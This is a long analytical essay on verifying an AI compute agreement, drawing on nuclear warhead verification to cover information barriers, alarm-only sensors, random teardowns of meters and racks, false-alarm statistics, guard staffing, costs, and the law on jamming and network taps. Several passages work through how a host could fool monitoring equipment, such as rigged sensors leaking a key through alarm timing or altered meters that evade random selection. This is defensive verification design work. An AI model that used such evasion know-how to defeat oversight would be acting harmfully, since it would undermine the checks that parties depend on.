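Measuring a real warhead is harder, because its radiation reveals how it is built. Scientists therefore developed the information barrier, a system that compares the secret measurement with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes a system that the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on from 1996 to 2002, in the Trilateral Initiative, to check for plutonium without revealing the owner's secrets. The owner would place a container inside a large box, and green or red lights would show whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The system would shut down if anyone opened the box.

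The difficulty was deciding who should supply the box. If the IAEA did, the Americans or Russians would examine it by secret methods, and they might reject it without giving a reason or never return it. The participants agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they had done so. American and Russian laboratories carried on, and by 2010 they had demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. The initiative's former head, Thomas Shea, still listed authentication among the unresolved issues in 2014, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

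Britain and Norway began building a smaller barrier in 2007. It runs on batteries, uses ordinary commercial parts and reports whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium exceeds a threshold. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They wrote the software in both a high-level language and low-level code to learn which was easier to authenticate. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), joint design helps both sides gain confidence, but authenticating the equipment and guarding it afterwards are elaborate and slow.

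In a 2010 exercise, the British team, playing the host, wouldn't describe the storage building or the containers in detail. Without those details, the Norwegian inspectors couldn't rule out that the host would fool the detector from outside, so they never settled on a way to use it. The same could happen in a datacentre, where even an accurate power meter is no use if the verifier doesn't know which machines the metered cable feeds.

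*Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 that ran into friction partly because the inspectors hadn't expected to justify their authentication tests. Listing the permitted tests in the agreement would help.

Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that, after almost thirty years of work on warhead inspection equipment, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would also trust. The host's secrets would be easier to protect in a datacentre, because a rack's power draw is much less sensitive than a warhead's design, but thousands of sensors would have to run for years.

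### Sensors that report only an alarm

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies a similar idea to the radio and sound sensors around a pod. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, and both sides would check that the sensors work as specified.

The draft proposes a way to enforce such limits on messages leaving the verifier's devices. The host splits the optical fibre and reads a copy of every message. It then forwards the message through its own equipment, which removes any information hidden in the light or the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the host forwarded the message correctly.

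Even an alarm can carry a little information. If it identifies one of 1,000 sensors, it conveys about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it can come at any second of the day, the timing adds about 16 bits. A rigged sensor that had somehow picked up a 256-bit encryption key could reveal it in ten false alarms. If the host's equipment released alarms only on the hour, the timing would add less than 5 bits, and the sensor would need about 18 alarms. The draft suggests a similar limit for deliberate faults in the checking facility, where each fault can leak one bit. The two sides would agree on a tolerable rate of faults, and a higher rate would raise suspicion.

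The time a measurement takes can also reveal secret information. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of a radiation detector that reveals a strong source by finishing early. A datacentre sensor should therefore report after a fixed period, whatever it measures.

Alarm-only sensors have two drawbacks for the verifier. A silent sensor may be broken, so it also has to send a regular signal that it is working. And when an alarm comes, the verifier has almost no data to investigate it with. One answer would be to keep the detailed readings on site in a store that neither the verifier nor the host can open alone.

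### Electronics simple enough to inspect

MacArthur and colleagues would ban "black boxes", parts that one side doesn't fully understand. They recommend devices that do as little as possible, with simple circuits, complete documentation and no secrets left in memory when the power is off.

Modern chips are a poor fit for this rule. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites research in which researchers sabotaged a chip by slightly changing its chemical make-up. The changes left the layout the same and would have been hard to find even with an electron microscope. Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, an early-1980s home computer. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit. The processor was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had thought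 of using it in a warhead detector, so its designers are very unlikely to have sabotaged it for that purpose. The prototype detected subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

It can record at most about 20,000 events a second. That is plenty for a power meter that takes two readings a second and compares them with a fixed limit, but far too slow for a network tap.

Buying parts anonymously, as Tolk recommends, makes it harder for an adversary to prepare altered ones for a particular customer. Another option is to avoid electronics. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a way to check warheads that protects the secret information by physical means, without software or circuits. A crude equivalent for a rack that has shut down might be a label that permanently changes colour when it gets hot.

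### A device from each side

Some tasks are too demanding for simple electronics, so each side uses its own device for them. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for a datacentre's network has no processor that both sides must trust. Fibre splitters, which contain no electronics, send a copy of the same traffic to each side's device, so each side can check the other's results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a checking facility where each side's computer runs the check separately, and nothing leaves the facility unless the two results agree.

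The gateway sometimes needs random numbers that neither side can rig, and gets them through a coin-flip protocol. In a typical version, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a fingerprint of it. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the fingerprints and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, because neither could change its number after seeing the other's.

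*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) divides a single device between the host and the inspector, each with its own display. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, so the inspector can't hide a transmitter in it. The inspector supplies the program that runs on that hardware, which makes the program difficult for the host to rig.

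Duplicate power meters would be simpler. Each side would clamp its own meter around the same cable. If the readings differed, one meter would be wrong, and a third from a sealed store of spares could show which.

### Installing one unit and taking others apart

Testing a device doesn't prove that it is honest. Tolk warns of hidden switches, which make equipment behave correctly in tests and give false results in use. To find one, somebody may have to take the device apart, but then nobody would trust it enough to install it. Random selection gets around this. MacArthur and colleagues describe a procedure that would work like this for power meters:

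1. Both sides design the meter together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host examines a batch of finished meters in private and certifies all of them.
3. The verifier picks one at random to install and others to take home.
4. The verifier takes its meters apart and compares them with the design. Any left over go into storage under both sides' seals.
5. Both sides test the chosen meter on site and start using it.

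The host's chance to cheat comes in the second step, before it knows which meter the verifier will install. Suppose there are ten meters, of which the verifier installs one and takes three apart. If the host has altered *k* of them, the chance that an altered meter goes into service and the other three reveal nothing is

(*k* / 10) × C(10 − *k*, 3) / C(9, 3)

| Meters altered | Altered meter in service, host not caught | Host caught |
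|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host's best choice is to alter two meters, but it is still four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. This assumes that taking a meter apart always reveals the alteration.

As with racks, random selection is unlikely to catch a single altered unit on a large site. If the verifier takes apart 50 sensors out of 1,050 and installs the rest, a host that altered only one has about a 5% chance of being caught. If it isn't caught, it could do its forbidden work wherever that sensor is installed. Somebody also has to guard the sensors from the moment of selection. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are not well understood.

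According to Tolk, random selection has to happen before the equipment measures anything sensitive, because the host won't let the equipment leave afterwards. For later checks, Vavrek and colleagues tested a method that leaves the device intact. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspector runs it through a secret, random series of settings and records the results. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. In their demonstration, the method detected two kinds of tampering. One attack falsified results only during the hour of a planned inspection, so the random settings included the date and time. A verifier might test a current sensor similarly with a secret series of currents, provided the host cannot undo any tampering before the test.

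### One false alarm a day

Honest equipment also makes mistakes. Suppose a site has 1,000 sensors and each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days on average. The site will then have

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 false alarm a day

or about 365 a year. If the host cheats once that year and a sensor detects it, only one alarm in 366 is real. A guard who dismissed every alarm as a fault would be right 99.7% of the time. To have only one false alarm a year across the site, each sensor would have to go 1,000 years between false alarms.

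Installing several sensors at each point is more practical. This table assumes that each sensor detects 90% of real violations, that the sensors fail independently, and that alarms count as agreeing if they go off on the same day.

| Sensors at each of 1,000 points | False alarms a year | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 365 | 90% |
| Two, and either can raise the alarm | 730 | 99% |
| Two, and both must agree | 0.4 | 81% |
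| Three, and at least two must agree | 1.1 | 97% |

Three sensors give by far the best combination, but the site needs 3,000 sensors in total. As with seals, the benefit shrinks if one cause, such as a power surge, affects all three at once.

### Settling whether it was a fault or cheating

Some results need little interpretation. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a host that can't produce the data behind a fingerprint has failed the check outright. Other mismatches are ambiguous and need an investigation. For an alarm from a radio sensor, the stages might be:

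1. Within minutes, software compares the alarm with neighbouring sensors, the repair log and the register of permitted devices.
2. Within hours, a guard and one of the host's staff give the sensor a known test signal and put a sealed spare beside it. If only the old sensor keeps raising alarms, it is probably faulty.
3. If the spare raises an alarm too, nobody moves anything in or out of the pod, and both sides search it.
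4. If the search finds nothing, the host opens the pod's records for that period inside the checking facility.
5. A joint panel decides whether the cause was a fault, cheating or unknown, and agreed consequences follow.

Most alarms should be resolved before they lead to a search. If each of the first two stages resolved 90% of the false alarms that reached it, 365 false alarms a year would lead to about four searches.

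Each stage also reveals more about the host, which gives the verifier a reason to fake alarms. The host may want extra alarms too, to wear down the guards. Both sides would therefore want a record of how often each sensor raises an alarm and a limit on how many cases can end as unknown.

The process has to be quick. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a system gives no warning if it exposes a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model. He calls for a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity and graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or loss of access to the other side's market.

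### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better sensors will necessarily make an agreement easier. He gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks lie.

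Better analysis increases the risk that monitoring data will expose the host's secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The host also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from stored data. If it restricts the data, the verifier is less certain. Domestic opponents of the deal then point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which again increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

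He sees the acceptable level of doubt as a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. No one could use an instrument to determine which number was right. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He also wants joint testing before negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it, and he considers filtering unproven against a hostile state.

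Alarm-only sensors seem to be a good example of filterability, because the host can read every message they send. Baker is also more optimistic about secrecy in general. Nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also accepted inspectors close to sensitive equipment. Baker thinks similar disclosure and inspection could work for AI chips if researchers first develop inspection methods that protect private data. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, which let governments get used to inspections.

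Nuclear history supports both of them. States accepted neutron counters but never agreed on a device for measuring warheads. A meter that shows whether a rack is off is closer to the neutron counter, while checking which model a running rack uses is closer to measuring a warhead, and Daley's argument applies much more strongly to that check.

### How much trust remains

These systems still require trust, although their designers sometimes describe them as if they didn't. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the scenario that contains Plan A, Friedman objects to the word "trustless". He argues that the two sides would still have to trust the initial declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections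 for spying.

The workshop report *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a system that doesn't require trust in either side's chips, and stresses that the equipment mustn't give attackers new ways in. In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, each side still trusts its own devices, and both sides trust splitters and other parts simple enough to inspect. The design also depends on guards and inspections.

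This answers Friedman's point about hardware, at least in theory, and mixed teams of inspectors reduce the risk from any one person. This arrangement doesn't help resolve disputes, though. If the two sides' devices give different results, the system can withhold the result and trigger an investigation, but somebody has to run it and both governments have to accept its outcome.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. A state can have little trust but high confidence. The two countries warn that inspectors who work with the same hosts for a long time may treat a good relationship as evidence that the hosts are not cheating.

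## Cost, staffing and speed of deployment

MIRI estimates that the shielding, filters, jammers and radio sensors in its design would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for a pod of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that would add 0.1% to 0.5% to the price of the pod. A 100 MW site with 600 racks in 75 pods would need $2.6 million to $11.3 million of parts, compared with $2.4 billion for the racks. MIRI calls the estimate a work in progress and assumes that the parts are mass-produced for AI clusters worldwide, so the first few pods would cost more.

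Metal is a tiny part of the cost. The sheet for one enclosure weighs about half a tonne and costs $310 to $445 before cutting and fitting. The cost of the power filters is uncertain, because today's are built by hand and their prices don't show what mass-produced ones would cost. For the low end of the range, MIRI's researcher doubled the total cost of a filter's main components to allow for assembly and testing. Each pod has 64 power cables, so every extra $1,000 on the price of a filter adds $64,000 per pod. The low and high estimates differ by only about $1,800 per cable.

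The estimate covers only parts and excludes installation, lost computing time, guards and inspections. The optical converters for a training pod would add to the cost. They sell for hundreds of dollars each, so 300 at $500 would cost $150,000, as much as the top of the estimated range.

Network taps cost extra too. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the lines leaving a datacentre would cost less than 0.01% of what the datacentre cost to build. Taps on the much busier links inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even though they would probably record only a random sample of the traffic. For the example site, that range is $4.8 million to $36 million, counting only the cost of the racks.

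According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, expects verification hardware as a whole to add a similar amount, perhaps 0.1% to 1%, to the cost of each new datacentre. He expects the initial bill to be in the single-digit billions of dollars.

### What a teardown costs

Taking apart ten of the site's 600 racks would destroy up to $40 million of hardware, at least three times the cost of the site's shielding and radio monitoring. If the host had altered six racks (1%), this would have only a 10% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require taking apart 235 racks, which would destroy up to $940 million of hardware.

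Spreading the same money over more racks may be better. A rack has 18 server trays, so $40 million also pays for taking apart one tray from each of 180 racks. If the host has altered every tray in its six racks, this has an 88% chance of finding one. If it has altered only one tray in each, the chance is about 10%, the same as from taking apart ten whole racks. But inspectors would disturb 180 racks instead of ten, and could miss a device hidden in the frame or the cabling.

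### How many guards

A year has 8,760 hours, and one employee works about 1,750 of them after weekends, holidays, sickness and training. Keeping one post staffed round the clock therefore takes about five people. A site with ten posts needs about 50 people, and 100 such sites need about 5,000.

Ten posts would provide only two guards each for the gate, patrols, camera monitoring, repair escorts and alarm response. The INF Treaty's limit of 30 residents per plant would fill only six posts. Larger sites would need more posts, because accelerator repairs grow with the number of chips. A 1,000 MW site could have about 60 repairs a day, and if each kept two guards busy for an hour, repairs alone would fill five posts.

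The number of sites is uncertain as well. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Guarding these would take 4,300 people. If the rest of the compute were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 195 sites in total, and guarding them would take almost 10,000 people.

The remaining sites are probably smaller, which would push the number up. In an earlier count, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites held about 15% of global AI compute, an average of more than 1% each. The 86 sites in the newer count average about 0.5%. Scher and Thiergart warn that even relatively small datacentres may need monitoring, because a host could spread a training run over several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each. Such a site has about 70 racks but still needs a gate, patrols and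 a control room. If it also took 50 people, it would need almost nine times as many guards per chip as the 100 MW site.

This is a strong argument for moving chips into fewer buildings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which countries would move almost all their chips to licensed datacentres that the other side could inspect.

### Compared with nuclear inspectors

The IAEA works on a much smaller scale. Nuclear Engineering International reports that its inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, an average of about 38 people on site a day worldwide. Ten posts at each of 100 datacentres would require 1,000 people on duty at all times. That is about 1.1 million eight-hour shifts a year, nearly 80 times the IAEA's days in the field.

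The gap is large because IAEA inspectors mostly visit sites rather than being stationed at them. The agency reported more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations in 2024, and it relied on seals and cameras between visits. In 2023 its inspectors averaged about 11 days in the field per location. At that rate, 195 datacentres would take about 2,100 days a year, or 15% of the IAEA's field time. The number of people an agreement needs therefore depends far more on whether it requires resident guards than on the exact number of sites.

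### A year at one site

The next table spreads the equipment over five years. It assumes that a guard costs $150,000 a year, including housing and travel.

| Item at a 100 MW site | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding, filters and radio monitoring | $2.6–11.3 million | $0.5–2.3 million |
| Network taps on internal links | $4.8–36 million | $1–7.2 million |
| 50 guards | – | $7.5 million |
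| One ten-rack teardown a year | – | $40 million |

Monitoring without the teardown costs $9 million to $17 million a year, or 0.4% to 0.7% of the price of the racks. The teardown raises the total to about $49 million to $57 million, or 2% to 2.4%. The table leaves out the computers that would recheck the host's work and any computing time the host loses.

Lost computing time could be expensive. If racks last five years, the site's hardware loses $480 million in value a year whether or not it is running. In an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack's memory and proving it had been wiped took about 24 hours. Wiping every rack monthly would take up about 3% of the site's computing time, worth some $16 million a year. The wipe may be much quicker if the rack contains no storage drives.

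### What slows a retrofit

**Airflow** is a difficulty for any enclosure, because chips that get too little air have to slow down or switch off. If 15% of the heat from a pod of eight 130 kW racks leaves by air, the air has to carry away about 156 kW. If the air warms by 15 °C, this takes nearly 9 cubic metres of air a second. At a low speed of 3 metres a second, the inlet and the outlet each need almost 3 square metres of open duct. The mesh and bends in MIRI's design resist the flow, so the ducts may have to be larger or the fans stronger. Eight older 40 kW racks cooled entirely by air would need about twice as much air.

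A metal pod needs a separate fire safety design because it can keep smoke from reaching the detectors on the hall's ceiling and keep water or gas from reaching a fire inside. It would probably need its own detectors and suppression system, and anyone working inside must be able to get out quickly. The walls also have to leave the clearances that local rules require around electrical panels, sprinklers and exits. If racks already fill the hall's floor, there may be no room for the walls.

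Maintenance requires opening the enclosures often, and each opening could damage the door contacts that keep radio signals in. Testing for leaks for 15 minutes after each of the site's 2,160 accelerator repairs a year would take inspectors 540 hours.

Installing a filter takes machines out of use because technicians have to disconnect a power cable. A $32 million pod that lasts five years loses about $17,500 in value a day, so three days of downtime cost about $53,000, which could be more than the cost of the parts. Where racks have two power feeds and either can carry the full load, technicians could fit filters to one feed at a time and keep the machines running.

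A shortage of filters could delay the rest of the deployment. The example site needs 4,800 of them, so 100 such sites need 480,000. If manufacturers hand-built 5,000 a month, they could supply about one site a month and would take eight years to supply all 100. MIRI notes that factories already mass-produce the components, so the bottleneck is assembly, and a government that paid for production lines could probably shorten that time a great deal.

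**Network taps** could take up a lot of floor space if every link needs its own server to process the traffic. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes bench tests on links of 400 gigabits a second. A 32-core server could fingerprint traffic at full speed when the packets were large, but not when they were very small. With one such server per link, a pod that only answers users might need four, which fit in a fifth of a rack. A training pod with 300 monitored links would need about 14 racks of servers to monitor eight racks of accelerators. Amodo expects custom programmable chips to be much smaller but has not yet tested them for this. It also thinks the newest links, which run at 1.6 terabits a second, would be difficult to monitor with current hardware.

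Copper cables inside racks are even harder to tap, because a tap can't simply split the signal as it can with light. Cankaya expects at least a year of lead time before manufacturing could start, and the companies that make the switches or signal boosters would have to cooperate.

Recruiting and training guards also takes time. If a school could train 200 guards in a three-month course, one school would need more than six years to train 5,000, and five schools would need 15 months. Each recruit also needs a background check, and the host may want to run its own. Many would have to speak the host's language, and some would need to know enough about servers to notice when a technician does something odd. If a fifth of the guards left each year, the schools would have to train 1,000 replacements a year.

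### Shutting down is quicker than monitoring

A shutdown avoids most of these obstacles.

| | Shutdown | Monitored operation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Locked breakers and simple rack meters | Meters fast enough to tell training from answering users |
| Data links | Almost nothing, while the power stays off | Network taps, enclosures, filters, jammers and radio sensors |
| Checking the work | Nothing | Computers that repeat a sample of it, and memory wipes |
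| Seals per pod | 32 | 44 to 188 |
| Staff | Guards and occasional inspectors | The same, plus repair escorts, technicians and investigators |

The list for monitored operation largely follows *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Almost everything on the shutdown list already exists. If each seal takes ten minutes, ten pairs of inspectors could fit all 2,400 seals at the 100 MW site in 40 hours. With no repairs to escort, four posts might be enough, which would take 20 people per site, or 2,000 for 100 sites.

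A shutdown costs the verifier little but is expensive for the host, which loses the use of hardware that depreciates by $1.3 million a day, plus whatever it would have earned. Even the expensive version of monitoring, with a teardown every year, costs about an eighth as much. A host that had agreed to shut down would therefore have a strong reason to help get the monitoring equipment ready, and sites could reopen one by one as it arrived.

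### What the pilots have built

In 2026 the largest pilots were still smaller than a single pod. Amodo's pilot of taps and recomputation covers one rack. Separate teams at Amodo work on packet fingerprints, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. Amodo's account gives no completion date.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first setup of two servers, with 16 H100 accelerators in total, running live workloads at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the accelerators are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded. The institute's team decides how to attack it, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan beforehand. The targets include estimating computation from power to within 10% and detecting when someone moves the accelerators. Lucid allows 18 months for the project.

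Sixteen accelerators are 1/36 of a pod and 1/2,700 of the example site. Lucid says that its system isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that they are correctly installed.

The physical work seems to be behind the rest. Amodo has graded the work needed for its approach, and Lucid reports that physical security, audits and checks on tap installation are all "not on track". *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same agenda, lists only four of 17 areas of work as active. It lists six as entirely physical, including shielding and tap installation, so software developers alone can't make progress on them.

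A shortage of people may be a bigger obstacle to building prototypes than a shortage of money. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Amodo, Lucid and the research organisation RAND were hiring in May to build prototypes, and that many of the approaches were not ready for use at scale. Participants were also interested in methods that need no retrofit, such as making the machines prove what is in their memory.

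### How long it would take

The monitoring equipment is expected to be ready fairly soon. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that Plan A's technology would take one to two years to get ready. Its author has recommended grants to organisations building that technology, so he knows the projects but may also favour them. Lucid's estimate of 18 months falls within that range, though Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024.

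"Ready" probably means that a design works and has survived attacks, not that every datacentre has the equipment. After a successful pilot, someone still has to build a full pod, set up factories, train guards and install the equipment hall by hall. Governments could start recruiting guards and ordering filters before the pilots finish, but they would risk wasting money if the design changes. If they wait for each step to finish before starting the next, the whole process would take four or five years: two for the technology, one for production and one or two for installation.

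According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI datacentre by power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the record will grow to about three and a half times its current level during Lucid's 18-month project. This growth makes a retrofit larger, but it also means that much of the capacity an agreement would cover doesn't exist yet. If total capacity doubled every year, buildings finished after today would hold three quarters of it in two years' time. Leaving room in them for enclosures, wider air ducts and taps would cost little while they are still being designed.

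## Laws that govern jamming, entry and surveillance

Most countries ban private jamming, so factories may be able to supply jammers before datacentre operators can legally use them. Many countries also restrict who can enter a business, intercept messages or film people at work.

Signing a treaty wouldn't necessarily change these laws. In the UK, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. The US Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Even a ratified treaty can't override the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches.

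### Who may use a jammer

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, lists three relevant sections of the Communications Act of 1934 in a notice (2020). Section 301 requires permission to operate a transmitter. Section 302(b) bans making, importing, selling or operating jammers. Section 333 bans deliberate interference with any authorised station or any station run by the US government. According to the FCC's *Cell Jammers, GPS Jammers, and Other Jamming Devices* (2012), the ban on jammers applies even on private property, and penalties can exceed $100,000 per violation.

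The federal government is exempt from section 333. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026), a ruling on jammers that stop drones, reasons that the section applies to a "person", a word that courts presume doesn't include the federal government. State and local governments are not exempt. A federal contractor can be exempt if a federal agency has effective control of the equipment, takes responsibility for the contractor's compliance and supervises whoever operates it. The FCC has also noted that manufacturers may sell jammers to the federal government for official use.

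The ruling extends the exemption only to contractors working for agencies that have authority to act against drones. But its argument about the word "person" seems to cover any jammer run by the federal government, so the easiest legal route may be for a federal agency to run the jammers in American datacentres.

This creates a problem under an agreement with China, because the US government would then be part of the host, and the host mustn't be able to predict the noise. To solve this, the agency could control the power switch while the verifier supplies the random numbers that generate the noise. China couldn't run the jammers itself, because Section 310(a) of the Communications Act bars foreign governments from holding station licences, as do the federal rules on radio experiments (eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service*).

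### Jamming inside a metal enclosure

Those rules also come close to making an exception for private operators, because they require no experimental licence for a radio device that operates entirely inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. A company could probably use this provision to test a jammer in a well-sealed laboratory room.

The exception is less certain to cover routine use in a datacentre, because it belongs to the rules for experiments and a pod's jammer might run for years. MIRI's enclosure also has air ducts and cable openings that would let a little noise escape, so the operator would have to show that the jamming was still "fully contained".

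Under the FCC's ruling *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026), a company with permission to test drone jammers doesn't break section 333 if it disrupts only equipment it controls. FCC rules define interference as the effect of "unwanted" energy, and the company wants the disruption. However, the ruling covers only tests of drone jammers, and a verifier doesn't control the host's hidden transmitter.

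One could argue that section 333 doesn't protect a hidden transmitter, because nobody authorised it. That argument may fail if the host uses ordinary Wi-Fi equipment. In 2014 the hotel company Marriott paid $600,000 to settle an FCC case about blocking guests' personal Wi-Fi hotspots, even though these need no individual licence.

On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to let state prisons jam smuggled mobile phones. According to *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (Neenan, 2026), the order creates a new category of unauthorised signals that includes those phones. Regulators might create a clearer exception for monitored pods with a similar rule that declares any unregistered transmission inside them unauthorised.

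The safeguards on prison jamming would carry over too. Prisons must test several times for interference outside their walls and notify officials if they move the jammers (Los Angeles Times, *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones*, 2026). They must also submit their plans to the FCC for review (Keith, *FCC to Vote on Prison Cell Phone Jamming Rule Thursday, Carr Says*, 2026). A metal pod should pass an interference test more easily than a prison wing.

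But this exception may not be secure. Before the vote, ITIF's *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) argued that the proposal contradicted section 333, and a court could agree. WVTF's *FCC votes to allow contraband cell phone jamming at state prisons* (2026) reported that one commissioner, Anna Gomez, dissented in part and worried about unintended disruption, though some outlets called the vote unanimous. The rule also took a long time. The FCC voted almost 14 months after proposing it, and South Carolina had tested a prison jammer as early as 2008. An act of Congress would give datacentre jammers a more secure legal basis than an FCC rule.

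### Jamming in Britain, Europe and China

In Britain, section 68 of the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006* makes it an offence to use any apparatus "for the purpose of interfering with wireless telegraphy". Read literally, this covers a jammer inside a sealed enclosure, because its purpose is to interfere with a hidden radio link. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to *Rules on using radio equipment* (2023) from Ofcom, the British regulator. Ofcom doesn't license jammers, but it sometimes issues trial licences for tests that are too remote, shielded or weak to cause interference outside the test area.

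DSIT's *Possession of radiofrequency jammers and the relevant legal framework* (2026), a British government call for evidence, says that nobody may use these trial licences for commercial or operational purposes. A pilot pod could get one, but a working datacentre probably couldn't. DSIT lists exemptions that include use by the Crown, the police, intelligence agencies, and the armed forces and their contractors. As in the United States, putting the government in charge seems to be the easiest route.

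In the European Union, electromagnetic compatibility rules require electrical equipment not to disturb radio communications, which prevents ordinary sales of jammers. National laws determine who may use one, so an agreement covering datacentres in several member states might need a separate exemption in each.

China's radio regulations (State Council, *中华人民共和国无线电管理条例*, 2016) forbid using a frequency without permission or causing harmful interference to lawful radio services. They also let the state impose radio controls for national security. Beijing could probably use that power to authorise jammers in its own datacentres without a new law.

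### Listening to radio signals and network traffic

Receive-only equipment raises far fewer legal problems. The FCC's *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2025), the proposal behind the prison rule, explains that detection systems need separate authorisation if they transmit to make a phone identify itself, but not if they only receive signals. In Britain, Ofcom generally requires no licence for a receiver.

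Decoding the signals is legally riskier. In Britain it is an offence to use radio equipment without authority to find out the contents, sender or addressee of a message meant for someone else, or to disclose what was learned. A sensor that measures only a signal's strength and direction should be lawful, but one that reads the device address in a Wi-Fi packet might not be, since the address can help identify the sender. American federal law also restricts intercepting the contents of messages and recording who sent them to whom, with exceptions that include consent.

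Network taps come closer to wiretapping because the traffic contains users' questions and the model's replies. The US federal Wiretap Act usually allows interception if one party to the conversation consents, so an AI company could agree to a tap on its own exchanges with customers. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. A cloud provider that only carries its customers' messages isn't a party to them and would need another legal basis.

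Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires both sender and recipient to consent to an interception that has no other lawful authority. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires the users' consent, but member states can make exceptions for purposes such as national security.

Sending the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic protects users' privacy but may not solve the legal problem. The tap has to copy each message before fingerprinting it, and a court could treat the copying as interception. A law implementing an AI agreement would therefore need to authorise the tap itself, and should also forbid its use for other surveillance.

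In China, the main difficulty is that the inspectors would be foreign. The radio regulations also appear to bar foreign organisations and individuals from monitoring radio signals there. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An AI inspectorate might not count as a law enforcement body, but few Chinese companies would want to risk relying on that. Anyone who gives a foreign body data that bears on national security could also face charges under the country's espionage law. China would need to give the inspectors express permission.

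### When American inspectors need a warrant

In 1975 a federal safety inspector tried to search the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with the owner, even though a federal law authorised such inspections.

The warrant the Court required is easier to get than one in a criminal case. The agency can show that it chose the company under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria, and doesn't need evidence that the company has broken the law. Choosing datacentres and racks at random should meet this standard. A judge can issue the warrant without warning the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

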